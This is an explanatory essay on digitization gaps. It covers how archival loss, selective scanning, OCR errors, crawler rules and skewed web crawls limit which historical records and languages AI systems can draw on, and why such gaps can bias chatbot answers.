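# Digitization gaps and how AI systems should signal missing evidence

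## What digitization gaps are and how they reach an AI's answer

A digitization gap is the difference between the records that exist and those available as machine-readable text. Parish registers, court files, council minutes, laboratory notebooks and newspapers in small languages often fall into these gaps because nobody has scanned them or because software cannot access the scans. Historians who work from online databases faced this problem before today's AI existed, but it has become more pressing because many people now put their questions to AI systems, which can only work from digital material. People reading a chatbot's answer cannot see the records that were unavailable to it, whereas visitors to an archive can at least see the shelves of unopened boxes.

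Archivists use an older term, *archival silence*, for a related problem. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary defines it as a gap in the historical record that results from "the unintentional or purposeful absence or distortion of documentation". A digitization gap can exist even where there is no archival silence. For example, a county record office may hold a complete, well-kept run of files on a subject, while a chatbot may have none of it to draw on.

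### One letter's path to an answer

Suppose a resident of a mill town wrote to the council about the smoke in 1931, and in 2026 someone asks a chatbot what the townspeople thought of the mill. A lot has to go right before the letter can inform the chatbot's answer.

First, the complaint has to be recorded. Most complaints never are, such as a neighbour's grumble over the fence. The anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot wrote in *Silencing the past* (2015, first published in 1995) that "Some occurrences are noted from the start; others are not." He described four moments at which silences enter history, starting with the making of sources, followed by the making of archives, of narratives and of history itself.

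The council then has to keep the letter. Offices throw most paper away, usually with good reason. The US National Archives says the federal government permanently keeps 1 to 3 percent of its records. It keeps executive orders, for example, but not receipts for pencils. Records are also lost by accident. Moss and Thomas recount in the essay collection *Archival Silences* that a single fire in Malawi in 1919 destroyed most government records from the previous 28 years.

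A surviving letter needs a catalogue entry, because readers won't order a box they don't know exists. When Moss and Thomas published, the National Archives of Malawi had catalogued none of its consignments of records from 1964 to 1990 because of staff shortages. A bad entry can do nearly as much harm as a missing one. One Ottoman catalogue lists two English army captains as "İslef Vekarper" and "İstfabak", and nobody can now identify them.

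Next, somebody has to choose the letter for scanning, because few archives can afford to scan everything they hold. The scan is a picture, so optical character recognition (OCR) software has to convert it to text before the words can be searched. In *INDRA*, Akselrad and Proctor (2026) describe a tool that lets a language model work through corporate papers released in lawsuits. They warn that OCR can misread even careful scans, especially of handwriting and old carbon copies. If it reads "smoke" as "srnoke", a search for "smoke" misses the letter.

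The archive also has to put the text online and keep it there. A web search won't find a digitized file that is only on a reading-room computer. Web pages also disappear, and *The Right to Be Remembered* (2025) lists expired links, lapsed domains, obsolete file formats and takedowns among the causes.

A page that people can read may be closed to crawlers, the programs that search engines and AI companies use to follow links and download web pages. A site owner can ask crawlers to stay away through a text file named robots.txt. The large AI companies run different crawlers for different jobs. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training material and OAI-SearchBot to find pages for ChatGPT's search feature, and a site can admit one while refusing the other. Anthropic has three, for training, for search and for fetching pages needed to answer a user's question. On October 30, 2026, it also began to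 recognise a general signal that sites can use to refuse AI training. So a chatbot's web search might find the letter even though no model was trained on it, or a model might have been trained on the letter even though the search can't find it.

Some sites block crawlers to protect their servers. Kansa (2026), in *Archaeology in the AI Era*, reports spending about a week on defences for Open Context, a non-profit publisher of archaeological data, because automated traffic was straining its server. The people who run such sites want the public to read their collections, but their defences may also block the AI systems through which much of the public now reads.

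A page that a crawler has downloaded may still be left out of a model's training data or a search index. OpenAI filters material before training. Google does not promise to add every page it processes to its index, the database it searches instead of the live web. When several pages have similar content, Google groups them and picks one to represent the group.

When someone asks a question, the search has to rank the letter high enough for the system to fetch it, and a letter that uses the words "soot" and "the stack" may match poorly with a question about air pollution. Even if the system fetches the letter, the model could easily omit a single resident's account, because a three-paragraph answer drawn from twenty documents must leave out most of what they contain.

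Not all documents go through these steps in this order. An email is already text, so it doesn't need to be scanned. A publisher can license its archive to an AI company without a crawler. The gist of the letter may also reach a model second-hand, if a historian quotes it in a book that later becomes training data. Akselrad and Proctor describe this for tobacco-industry papers, parts of which reach models through newspapers, court records and scholarship. They are suspicious of quotations that arrive this way, because a model is more likely to make up the wording of a document from its training data than of one supplied with the question.

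### Trained-in knowledge and retrieval

Text reaches an AI's answer through trained-in knowledge or retrieval. Trained-in knowledge is what a model can state without looking anything up. Retrieval means searching documents when a question is asked and answering from what the search finds.

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and code that uses them to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the numbers to make the correct next word slightly more probable, and it repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. To complete "The capital of France is" correctly, the model has to encode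 something about France in these numbers. It acquires knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict text.

Training does not give a model a searchable library of the texts it learned from. A teaching card from *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), headed "ChatGPT is not a database", explains that the model has no internal lookup procedure. OpenAI likewise states that its models do not keep copies of their training text, though it also removes duplicates from the data to lower the risk that a model will repeat passages. A model therefore cannot check a list of its training texts to see whether the mill-town letter was among them.

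How often something appears in the training data also matters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains that patterns common in the training data become common in the output, while rare ones stay rare. A model trained on trillions of words may retain nothing usable from a single letter. Training data also has an end date, called the knowledge cutoff. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a cutoff of September 2024. Outsiders can seldom check what the training data contains, because the makers of most commercial models do not publish a detailed account of it.

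In retrieval, a search program looks through a collection or the web for passages that seem relevant to the question. It adds them to the model's input along with the question, and the model then writes its answer. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, and it does not change the model's weights. The model uses the passages much as a student uses a book in an open-book exam. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) treats trained-in and retrieved knowledge as complementary, because a searchable store can hold text that was not in the model's training data. Retrieval can also give readers sources to check, which trained-in knowledge cannot do reliably.

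A retrieval system can search only its own collection. The European Parliament's archives and the National Library of Luxembourg both offer chatbots that answer questions from their holdings. Finn and Khosrowi, in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’*, point out that such assistants have access only to the sources that the institution has prioritized for digitization. Akselrad and Proctor compare the model in their own tool to a research assistant in a reading room who can work on the papers on the table but "cannot check the shelves or leave the room".

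Many answers mix the two routes, and the prose doesn't show which one a sentence came from. If a search returns two letters about the mill, a chatbot may add what its training contained about mill towns in general. A reader may then mistake a general statement about mill towns for a finding about this one. INDRA addresses this by attaching a visible tag to any claim that goes beyond the documents supplied.

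### Which 3 percent remains

The losses along the path multiply. Say that 1,000 letters about the mill survive in the council's archive. All the numbers here are invented.

| Stage | Letters left | Share of the previous stage | Share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving in the archive | 1,000 | – | 100% |
| Catalogued | 300 | 30% | 30% |
| Scanned | 60 | 20% | 6% |
| Legible to software | 45 | 75% | 4.5% |
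| Open to crawlers | 30 | 67% | 3% |

An AI system that depends on the open web can reach 30 of the 1,000 letters. Coverage is the share of all relevant records that a collection, database or training set contains, so coverage for a question about the whole correspondence is 3 percent. Most of the loss happens before any computer is involved. Flawless OCR and a website open to every crawler would raise coverage only to 6 percent. The total of 1,000 leaves out every letter that the council threw away, so even 3 percent overstates the coverage.

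Three percent of the letters may be plenty or close to useless, depending on which letters they are. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 letters complain about the mill and 300 defend it. If the 30 reachable letters were a random draw, about 21 would be complaints, and the number would nearly always fall between 16 and 26. A chatbot's answer based on those 30 letters, that most letter-writers disliked the mill, would be right.

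However, the steps in the table don't select letters at random. OCR works better on type than on handwriting. Suppose 250 of the letters are typed and come from managers, suppliers and officials, and 50 of these are complaints. The other 750 are handwritten and come from residents, and 650 of these are complaints. If all 30 letters that get through are typed, and are typical of the typed ones, then 6 will be complaints and 24 will defend the mill, so the AI will answer that the town broadly supported it.

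This is skew, a systematic difference between the records included and those left out. Adding more of the same kind of record does not correct it. Sixty typed letters would be skewed in the same way as 30, but would seem more authoritative. In *The Presence of Absence*, an essay for the Royal Historical Society, Waddington (2026) argues that training data should itself count as an archive, because decisions about what to record, what to digitize and which institutions to trust have shaped it.

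Even a random sample of an archive is little use for some questions. If a user asks whether anyone warned the council about a cracked boiler, the answer may depend on a single letter. A random 3 percent of the archive has only a 3 percent chance of including that letter, so finding no warning there is very weak evidence that nobody gave one.

Recall, the share of relevant records in a collection that a search finds, is easy to confuse with coverage. Suppose the user asks for complaints about the mill. The typed collection holds 6 of the 700 that survive, so its coverage for this question is below 1 percent. If the search finds 5 of those 6, its recall is 83 percent. The search tool's maker could truthfully advertise that figure, but the user would still have only 5 of the 700 complaints. A recall test limited to the collection cannot reveal the 694 complaints missing from it.

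A blind spot is a gap in the evidence that affects an answer and that the system does not report. The chatbot has a blind spot when it describes a contented mill town from 30 typed letters without mentioning that they were all it had. If it had added that it could find no letters from residents, the evidence would still be missing, but the reader would know to be careful.

### Three kinds of absence

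When an answer leaves something out, or a chatbot reports that it found nothing, the user cannot tell from that alone why the information is missing. There are at least three possible reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The information may never have been recorded. *The Curious Language Model* (2025) sorts knowledge by how a language model could obtain it, and one of its categories is what people know but no available text contains. Better search cannot find this knowledge, so someone has to ask the people who have it while they are alive. Some things are not yet known to anyone, and finding them out takes an experiment. Burned records can, for practical purposes, be grouped with information that was never recorded, although a register or a later letter may still mention them.

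A record may also exist on paper without having been digitized, as with the uncatalogued files in Malawi. Someone can get to it by travelling to the archive, asking an archivist for help or having it scanned, but only if somebody suspects that it is there. One contributor to *Archival Silences* asks, "if it hasn't been digitized does it even exist?", and answers that for all intents and purposes it does not. That describes how researchers behave well enough, but anyone who can visit the archive may still be able to read the record.

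The third possibility is that the record is digital but the system did not reach it. The Industry Documents Library at the University of California, San Francisco holds some 150 million pages of corporate papers, scanned and open to the public, yet Akselrad and Proctor describe it as inaccessible to general chatbots. To make the pages usable by a model, they had to copy them into separate storage, which took six weeks of round-the-clock processing. A user with an ordinary question can avoid that work by searching the library's own website.

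Failures of this third sort can occur in one session and not in another. While Waddington was using ChatGPT to study *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938, it pointed to a mention of the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary. Waddington checked the diary and found the entry. In a later session, ChatGPT's answer was that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. Someone who read only the second answer could reasonably have concluded that no such entry was ever written.

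## How archives select documents for scanning and what scanning loses

### How much archives have scanned

Most paper in archives is out of an AI system's reach because nobody has scanned it. The exact amount is hard to determine because institutions count different things. The *Record Group Explorer*, where the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) tracks its scanning, put the share of its textual pages online at 3.78 percent in April 2026. NARA gets this figure by dividing 462 million scans, which it can count, by 12.2 billion pages, which it estimates by assuming 2,500 pages per cubic foot of textual records. If a cubic foot held 2,000 pages, the share would be 4.7 percent.

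The share will rise slowly. NARA's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan* sets a target of 750 million pages online by 2030, about 6 percent of the present estimate. NARA also took in 88,498 cubic feet of analogue records in 2024, according to *National Archives by the Numbers*. At 2,500 pages per cubic foot, that would be about 221 million pages if it was all paper, and NARA plans to put only 60 to 70 million pages online each year.

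The National Archives in Britain offers around 7 percent of its records online. A record is any item with its own catalogue description, whether a single will or a file of several hundred pages, so this figure can't be directly compared with NARA's 3.78 percent.

The National Archives of India has moved much faster. ThePrint's *National Archives of India digitises 20 crore pages* (2026) reports that the archive digitized only 2 million pages in the three decades after 1990, then sped up in 2021 and again in 2024, when it set out to scan 300 million pages in two years. It missed that deadline. The archive's *Information Technology* lists 204 million pages online as of April 27, 2026, which is 60 percent of its roughly 340 million pages. That is less than half the number NARA has online, because the Indian holdings are much smaller. The scanning contract asks for TIFF, JPG and PDF files, which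 may contain only an image of each page. The 60 percent therefore measures the pages a person can view, and the share that exists as searchable text could be far lower.

In the ENUMERATE survey, European museums, libraries and archives report on their own collections. In 2017 they had digitized an average of 22 percent across 28 countries, according to infoDOCKET's *Charting Trends in Digitisation of European Heritage Collections* (2017). Almost 1,000 institutions answered, according to Arendsen's *Charting trends in digitisation of heritage collections*. Many of them hold objects as well as papers, so a photograph of a vase counts towards the total. The total also includes items that are not online, since online availability is a separate question in the survey, according to Europeana's *Digital collections* (2020). In an earlier round, summarized in IASA's *State of digitisation in Europe's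 cultural heritage institutions*, the figure was about 20 percent, and the institutions thought that 23 percent of their holdings did not need digitizing.

### How archives choose

Demand strongly influences what archives scan, and much of it comes from people tracing their ancestors. Vervoorst and Thompson-Baum (2017), in *Digitisation at The National Archives UK*, report that their institution worked with outside partners to put its main family-history series online. Its programme then became more "opportunistic and demand-driven", and the projects got harder, with mixed formats and more papers in need of conservation. As a result, according to The National Archives' *What's online*, census returns, First World War soldiers' records and passenger lists are on the sites of companies such as Ancestry and Findmypast, which usually charge. Although these records are online, a crawler will generally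 not get past the payment page.

American records show the same influence. In 2022 the US National Archives credited partners such as Ancestry and FamilySearch, a genealogy organisation, with more than 153 million digitized pages. Its online catalogue then held 205 million, according to *National Archives Tops 200 Million Digitized Pages in Online Catalog* (Tudico, 2022), so about three quarters came from partners. A company that sells subscriptions to family historians has good reason to scan passenger lists but little reason to scan a drainage board's letters.

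Archives also find it easier to scan what they have already catalogued. The National Archives' *UK Archives Sector Survey 2025* (2025) gathered answers from 330 British archive services, which on average had fully catalogued 55 percent of their collections and had no list at all for 21 percent. Accredited services and local authorities answered at much higher rates than the rest, so the average for all archives may well be worse. In a small archive, scanning competes with keeping the reading room open for money and staff. Of the surveyed services that disclosed a budget, 45 percent had £50,000 a year or less, and the median service had two and a half paid staff.

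Copyright skews scanning towards older material. The twentieth century left more material to scan than earlier periods did, but the historian Ian Milligan writes in *Illusionary Order* that much of it is "mired in copyright".

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archives in Geneva document a century and a half of wars, has published its criteria. In 2025 it drew up a table to rank its series, which are groups of related files, on four points:

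- how fragile the papers are and how well they are stored
- how often readers consult them
- how relevant they are to the history of the ICRC
- whether finding aids exist that let people search within them

Two equally fragile series can rank differently for scanning. One may have a good index and monthly requests, while the other has no list of contents, so hardly anyone requests it. The first ranks higher on use and finding aids. It may also rank higher on relevance, since it is hard to argue for the importance of papers that nobody has read. Once it is searchable online, more people will cite it, and the next round of selection will count those citations as demand. Of the four criteria, only fragility can reliably move a neglected series up the list.

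These rules skew which documents get scanned, though they are reasonable for an archive with limited money. Scanning heavily used papers reduces handling of the originals, and a scan without a description is hard to find.

The ICRC's programme also shows that digitization can reduce access for a time. The contractor cannot do the work in Geneva, so the files have to leave the building. The ICRC lists 27 series as withdrawn, including files on the Spanish Civil War, on children and on minorities, and expects them back between January and May 2027. Only one of these series has a copy on microfilm or microfiche. After the files return, readers will still have to use the originals for a few years, because the ICRC's online platform cannot yet show the scans. The ICRC tries not to send series on similar subjects together, because one transport accident could then destroy most of the evidence on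 a subject and cause what it calls "source effects". People who ask a chatbot about these files in the meantime risk getting invented archival references, a problem the ICRC has had to warn readers about.

### How searchable newspapers changed Canadian history

Researchers tend to shift towards sources they can search. Milligan measured this in Canada, where the *Toronto Star* and the *Globe and Mail* became available in searchable databases in 2002. Milligan collected 1,025 doctoral theses in Canadian history from 1997 to 2010, converted their 444,708 pages from images to text and wrote a program to count how often each newspaper's name appeared. A thesis seldom takes less than three years, so Milligan expected any effect to appear from 2005. For comparison, Milligan also counted mentions of newspapers without such a prominent database.

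| Newspaper | Prominent database from 2002 | Mentions in 1998 (67 theses) | Mentions in 2010 (69 theses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toronto Star* | Yes | 74 | 753 |
| *Globe and Mail* | Yes | 58 | 708 |
| *Montreal Gazette* | No | 136 | 162 |
| *Toronto Telegram* | No | 31 | 19 |

In 1998 the *Gazette* had nearly twice as many mentions as the *Star*. By 2010 the *Star* had more than four times as many as the *Gazette*. A single year's count can mislead because one thesis about press coverage may name a newspaper hundreds of times. In 2008, one thesis supplied more than half of all mentions of the *Globe and Mail*. Milligan also calculated yearly averages without the outliers, and mentions of the two digitized papers still rose relative to the others. The share of theses that mentioned the *Star* at all rose less steeply, from 18.5 percent in 1997–2002 to 33 percent in 2005–2010, so much of the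 increase came from theses that mentioned it more often.

The databases may not be the whole cause. Milligan points out that Library and Archives Canada, the national archive, was cutting services for visitors and that universities were pressing students to finish sooner. But those pressures made online sources more attractive, so they would have had their effect largely by steering students to the databases. Milligan also found no clear shift in the theses' broad topics, so students seem to have kept asking much the same questions but looked for the answers in different newspapers.

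The historian Lara Putnam argues in *The Transnational and the Text-Searchable* (2016) that before text search, historians had to decide where to look before they could find anything. Looking abroad was expensive, so most stayed within one country's archives. Now they "can find without knowing where to look". For example, Putnam came across "Benbow's Follies" in a 1931 newspaper from Limón, Costa Rica, and took three minutes on Google Books to identify William Benbow as an African American showman with roots in New Orleans. In digitized newspapers from Kingston and Pittsburgh, she then found scores of articles and advertisements about decades of Caribbean tours that none of the histories of American music had mentioned.

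Putnam values finds like this but worries about what they crowd out. Much of the searchable material is newspapers, which are full of activists, performers and travellers. "Rural people, illiterate people, people who stayed put" are much harder to find in them. Historians also tend to attribute events to causes they can see, so if printed debates are suddenly easy to trace across borders, scholars may start crediting those debates with events that had more to do with who owned the land. A keyword search also skips the surrounding material. Someone who reads through a box of police letters looking for one name learns how the police worked, which a researcher who searches for the name would miss.

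Putnam concedes that the problem is partly an old one, since national archives had steered historians towards national stories for over a century. The dominance of English is also shrinking as other countries digitize. In China, a project on the Qing dynasty had already digitized over 1.5 million documents by the time Putnam wrote. Milligan's finding that broad topics held steady is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument, at least up to 2010. But even historians who know all this now have to weigh archive trips differently. In The New York Times' *A.I. Is Poised to Rewrite History. Literally* (2025), Putnam compares this change to what economists call Baumol's cost disease. When some work becomes much faster, the work that hasn't sped up looks too expensive by comparison. Work in a distant archive takes as long as it ever did, but a historian who spends a month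 there could now use that time to follow hundreds of leads from home.

### How text recognition fails

Developers designed OCR software mainly for office documents, and old newspapers differ from those in many ways. Milligan lists unusual typefaces, smudges and uneven spacing from hand-set type. The uneven spacing can make the software split a word in two or run two words together. Early systems often lost words hyphenated across two lines. Many newspapers were also copied to microfilm and then scanned from it, losing some detail each time.

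Milligan gives text-recognition software a success rate of 80 to 90 percent for newspaper articles that companies digitized around 2002, and around 40 percent for the worst seventeenth- and eighteenth-century collections. Suppose the software gets 85 percent of words right and its mistakes are independent. An exact search for a three-word name will find 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61 percent, of the places where it appears. An article that repeats the name is easier to find, but searches still miss some important pages. When Milligan searched for coverage of a 1973 strike at the company Artistic Woodwork, the *Globe and Mail* database returned the continuation of a long feature on an inside page. It missed the front page, which had the headline, the picture and the start of the story.

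Engineers usually measure OCR quality by the character error rate. They compare the output with a correct transcription and calculate

CER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of wrong characters, D the number of missing ones, I the number of extra ones and N the length of the correct text. The word error rate is the same sum with words in place of characters. A CER of 5 percent sounds good. But at that rate, again assuming independent errors, an eight-letter word comes through intact only 66 percent of the time, so an exact search misses a third of them.

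The measure also gives every wrong character the same weight. The software makes one error whether it turns the name Hale into "Ha1e" or "Hall". A reader will probably spot "Ha1e", but "Hall" makes a letter of complaint appear to come from somebody else.

Software can also scramble text by reading straight across columns. If one newspaper column has "The council met / on Tuesday" and the next has "Fresh oysters / sold daily", the output is "The council met Fresh oysters on Tuesday sold daily". Every letter is correct, but a search for "met on Tuesday" fails. Beyene and Dancy (2026), in *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics*, argue that a system can scramble columns like this and still have a perfect character error rate (CER). That is true if testers score each line separately. If they compare the text of the whole page in reading order, the scrambling raises the error rate sharply,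 but they still can't tell from the rate alone whether the software misread the letters or the columns.

### Black newspapers and the tests that leave them out

Beyene and Dancy examined whether the people who build and test OCR systems use documents like the historical Black press of the United States. They screened 78 papers from 2006 to 2025 and compared 13 major systems and seven benchmarks, which are standard sets of test documents. Black newspapers rarely appeared in the reported training data or the benchmarks. At least five of the systems were trained on a collection of about 42 million pages that came out of lawsuits against tobacco companies, so their training included many twentieth-century business letters. Only three systems had published numerical results for historical scans. One of these, olmOCR 2, scored 82.3 percent on old mathematics scans and 47.7 percent on old scans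 in general, even though its training data included 20,000 historical and handwritten documents.

They then ran three systems on a page of *The Weekly Advocate*, a Black newspaper published in New York in 1837, and each failed differently. Tesseract, a long-established open-source program, misread the vertical lines between columns as text and read across them, so that poetry ran into civic reports. Surya, a newer system, repeated strings of characters when it reached the heavy type. The most advanced of the three, olmOCR 2, made up part of its output by replacing names on the page with more probable words. Historians worry most about this last failure because the result reads smoothly.

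One page cannot show how common these failures are, and Beyene and Dancy had no correct transcription to score against. Their review of the benchmarks is stronger evidence. A developer who never tests on pages like those of Frederick Douglass's *The North Star*, with seven narrow columns of tiny type, cannot notice that the system fails on them. The problem is fixable. Beyene and Dancy cite work in which extra training on nineteenth-century Gothic type cut errors by 84 percent. In 2025 the Library of Congress began reprocessing the text of early batches in its newspaper collection, which includes 344 African American titles.

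### Cheap transcription of handwriting

Handwriting was long the hardest case, because every writer forms letters differently and joins them up. Specialist programs could learn a particular hand, but often only after someone had transcribed many pages to train them. Language models that accept images have changed this. *Unlocking the Archives* (Mark Humphries and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 50 handwritten English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, without training them on the handwriting. The models got 5.7 to 7 percent of characters wrong, somewhat fewer than Transkribus, a leading specialist program. When the researchers had a model correct a first transcription, the best result had errors in 1.8 percent of characters and 3.5 percent of words. The models were also about 50 times faster than the specialist software, at roughly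 a fiftieth of the cost.

Those models are now old. In November 2025, Humphries reported that Google's Gemini 3 got fewer than 1 character in 100 wrong on such documents, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. For English handwriting of this period, reading the page is no longer the main obstacle. Better transcription could undo some of the skew that OCR introduced. In the mill town example, the residents wrote by hand and the managers typed, so software that reads both equally well would capture many more complaints. The gain could be especially large for archives with millions of page images and little accompanying text.

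Results on English letters may not carry over to other scripts and languages. Beyene and Dancy cite a test of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on Russian manuscripts of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In 59 percent of its errors, the model inserted characters from the wrong period, which made the text look old but didn't match the page. Language models tend to make plausible errors, which are harder to spot than the obvious gibberish that older OCR software tends to produce. It is safest to keep the image next to the transcription so that readers can check any name or number that matters.

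No transcription program can recover ink that a poor microfilm copy failed to capture. A model may fill the gap with a likely word, which is worse than leaving it blank. Transcription can also lose content that is not in words. Zichert and Simons (2026) point out in *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* that formulae, tables, figures and diagrams typically drop out when researchers turn scientific documents into plain text for older computational methods. A transcribed letter has no watermark, and unless someone records the letter's place in the file, readers cannot tell which reply it was pinned to.

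Transcription also cannot help with the more than 96 percent of NARA's textual pages that are not online as scans, but it could change which pages archives scan next. The ICRC favours series for scanning that already have finding aids. If a model can read the scans and draft a list of their contents, an archive has less reason to pass over an unlisted box, provided it can pay someone to photograph the pages.

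## How uneven text becomes uneven model knowledge

### From web pages to a training set

After an archive has scanned, transcribed and put a page online, the page still has to get into a training set before a model can learn from it. It often gets there through Common Crawl, a non-profit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away. Each monthly crawl typically holds more than two billion pages. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, which found that at least 64 percent of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

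The crawler gives priority to sites with high harmonic centrality, so these pages are not a random sample of the web. Harmonic centrality measures how closely the rest of the web links to a site. It is the sum of 1/d over all other sites, where d is the smallest number of links that lead from the other site to this one. A site that 10,000 others link to directly gets 10,000 points from those alone. A local history society whose only incoming link is from the county council gets one point from the council, half a point from each site that links to the council, and so on. The crawler therefore gives the society's transcriptions low priority, however good they are.

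Companies and researchers then clean the crawl, and every step can remove good records along with the junk. Software first identifies each page's language. Common Crawl's detector recognises 160 languages, according to Vaughan, an engineer there, so a page in any other language gets a wrong label or none. Quality filters often rely on simple thresholds, such as a minimum number of words. *DCAD-2000* (2025) points out that average word counts differ so much between languages that one threshold cannot suit them all. Pages in a language that expresses a whole English phrase in one word will fail a 50-word minimum far more often. To address this, FineWeb-2, a large multilingual training set, uses thresholds tuned for more than 1,000 languages, which took a lot of computing.

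Deduplication keeps one copy of a text that appears at many web addresses, so a press release on 500 websites counts once. But software that also removes near-duplicates can discard separate records that share most of their wording, such as two burial entries written on copies of the same printed form.

Crawler bans remove pages before any of this cleaning starts. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, and it cites a 2025 paper which found that models lose almost no general knowledge when such refusals are respected. That is reassuring about facts that many sites repeat, such as a national election result. But if a town's only newspaper blocks crawlers, there may be no other report of the council meeting, and a test of general knowledge would not detect the loss.

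### Languages with many speakers and few pages

English accounts for about two fifths of the pages in Common Crawl. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of the crawl with its share of the world's speakers. The last column below is the crawl share divided by the speaker share.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of the world's speakers | Ratio |
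|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

German has more pages per speaker than English, while Arabic has less than a tenth as many. The July 2026 crawl is similar. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that 40.6 percent of the crawl's pages are in English, 1.3 percent in Turkish, 0.7 percent in Persian and 0.65 percent in Arabic.

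The differences are much larger further down the list. In the March 2026 crawl, according to *M-GATE* (2026), Polish, with 40 million speakers, had 2.04 percent of pages, while Assamese, a language of north-east India with 23.6 million speakers, had 0.004 percent. Polish thus had about 300 times as many pages per speaker. The true gap is probably smaller, because the crawl tends to undercount languages in non-Latin scripts. Languages with far more speakers can also have small shares. Hindi, the world's third most spoken language, makes up about 0.2 percent of the crawl, according to *Chitrakshara* (2026). *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026) reports that Bengali has about 285 million speakers but less than 0.5 percent of web content.

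Some of this imbalance may come from the crawl rather than the web. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from the internet language observatory OBDILCI, put English at about 20 percent of the whole web in April 2026, Chinese at 19 percent and Hindi at 3.8 percent. The survey company W3Techs finds English on 49.6 percent of websites. These figures measure different things, and OBDILCI's are partly estimates, so they can't show how far the crawl differs from the web. But Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content", and since late 2024 it has asked volunteers for web addresses in other languages. By an early count, 67 people had helped add about 4,700 addresses, a small number for a crawl of two billion pages.

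When a language has few web pages, a handful of publishers can supply a large share of them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that in FineWeb-2, the state media of one or a few governments supplied 5 to 18 percent of the pages in several languages with little text online. The figure for Chinese was 0.2 percent, because its many state media pages are among far more pages from other sources. A model may therefore be trained on less text about a small country and learn a more official version of events there.

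*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) compares the offline and online strength of 7,613 languages. The offline score combines the number of first-language speakers with how reliably parents pass the language on. The online score combines the language's presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, a language archive and Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models. The paper classes 27 percent of the languages, about 2,000, as "invisible giants", which are strong in daily life but nearly absent online. Javanese, for instance, has more than 69 million speakers but far less online text than expected for a language of its size, while Icelandic has a large digital presence with only about 320,000 speakers.

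The study's summary goes further and gives all 2,000 languages "millions of speakers", which can't be right. If each had at least two million speakers, that would take four billion people, half of humanity. The study counts a language as strong if it scores above the median, and the list includes thousands of very small languages, so a language can score above the median with a modest number of speakers. The published shares also put 60 percent of languages above the median, but at most half can be above it. The study gives good evidence that some very large languages are scarce online, but its count of them isn't reliable.

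Rare scripts are also at a disadvantage when software splits training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software chooses tokens by frequency, so a common English word gets its own token, while a single letter of a rare script may take several. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) compares 45 scripts and finds that Limbu, from the eastern Himalaya, needs 31.7 times as many tokens per character as English. The difference for the same content is smaller, because a Limbu character can stand for a whole syllable and so carries more than an English letter. Fukui therefore overstates the gap in concluding that a Limbu speaker pays 31.7 times as much for the same content. Still, the few Limbu texts that reach a model are split into small pieces, which makes them harder to learn from.

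### A model made from one library's books

For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 54 billion tokens of English text, all from 1700 to 1913, so that historians and social scientists could use it without the risk of hindsight. They published the make-up of the training set, so outsiders can trace the model's knowledge back to its sources.

| Source | Millions of tokens | Share |
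|---|---|---|
| Books from Harvard Library | 52,736 | 97.68% |
| Books from the British Library | 915 | 1.69% |
| Debates in the British Parliament | 193 | 0.36% |
| Royal Society scientific papers | 70 | 0.13% |
| Trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court | 39 | 0.07% |
| Literary texts, dialogues, tracts and pamphlets | 32 | 0.06% |

The model's knowledge of two centuries therefore comes very largely from what Harvard acquired, kept and scanned. Nobody at Harvard was trying to build a balanced sample of what English speakers wrote before the First World War. Luo and colleagues added the smaller collections to bring in other kinds of writing, but everything apart from the two book collections makes up 0.6 percent of the text. The trial records, in which servants and shopkeepers gave evidence in something close to their own words, supply fewer than one token in a thousand. A mill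 worker's letter to the council would be included only if somebody had printed it in a book.

Cleaning narrowed the corpus a little more. Luo and colleagues discarded fragments with a high proportion of capital letters or symbols, which removes OCR debris but could also remove price lists and tables of accounts. They also deleted library stamps such as "Harvard College Library", because later additions to a book could give the model modern information. That was sensible, but it removed some of the evidence of which libraries the books came from.

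Luo and colleagues' test of the model's historical knowledge can't reveal what the corpus lacks. It starts from 2,344 events on Wikipedia's century timelines. For the recall questions, they kept only events that a modern Google model could explain and date correctly, so the questions exclude any event that Wikipedia omits or that the Google model failed on.

### Why models forget rare facts

Training reduces a model's average error over all its text, so each fact counts roughly in proportion to how often it appears. If a thousand documents mention a treaty, the training program adjusts the weights a thousand times in much the same direction. The documents' varied wordings also help the model answer however a user phrases the question. A fact in a single document may get only one small adjustment, which later training on other texts can undo. A model also has a limited number of weights, and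 using them to store common facts lowers its average error more than using them to store rare ones.

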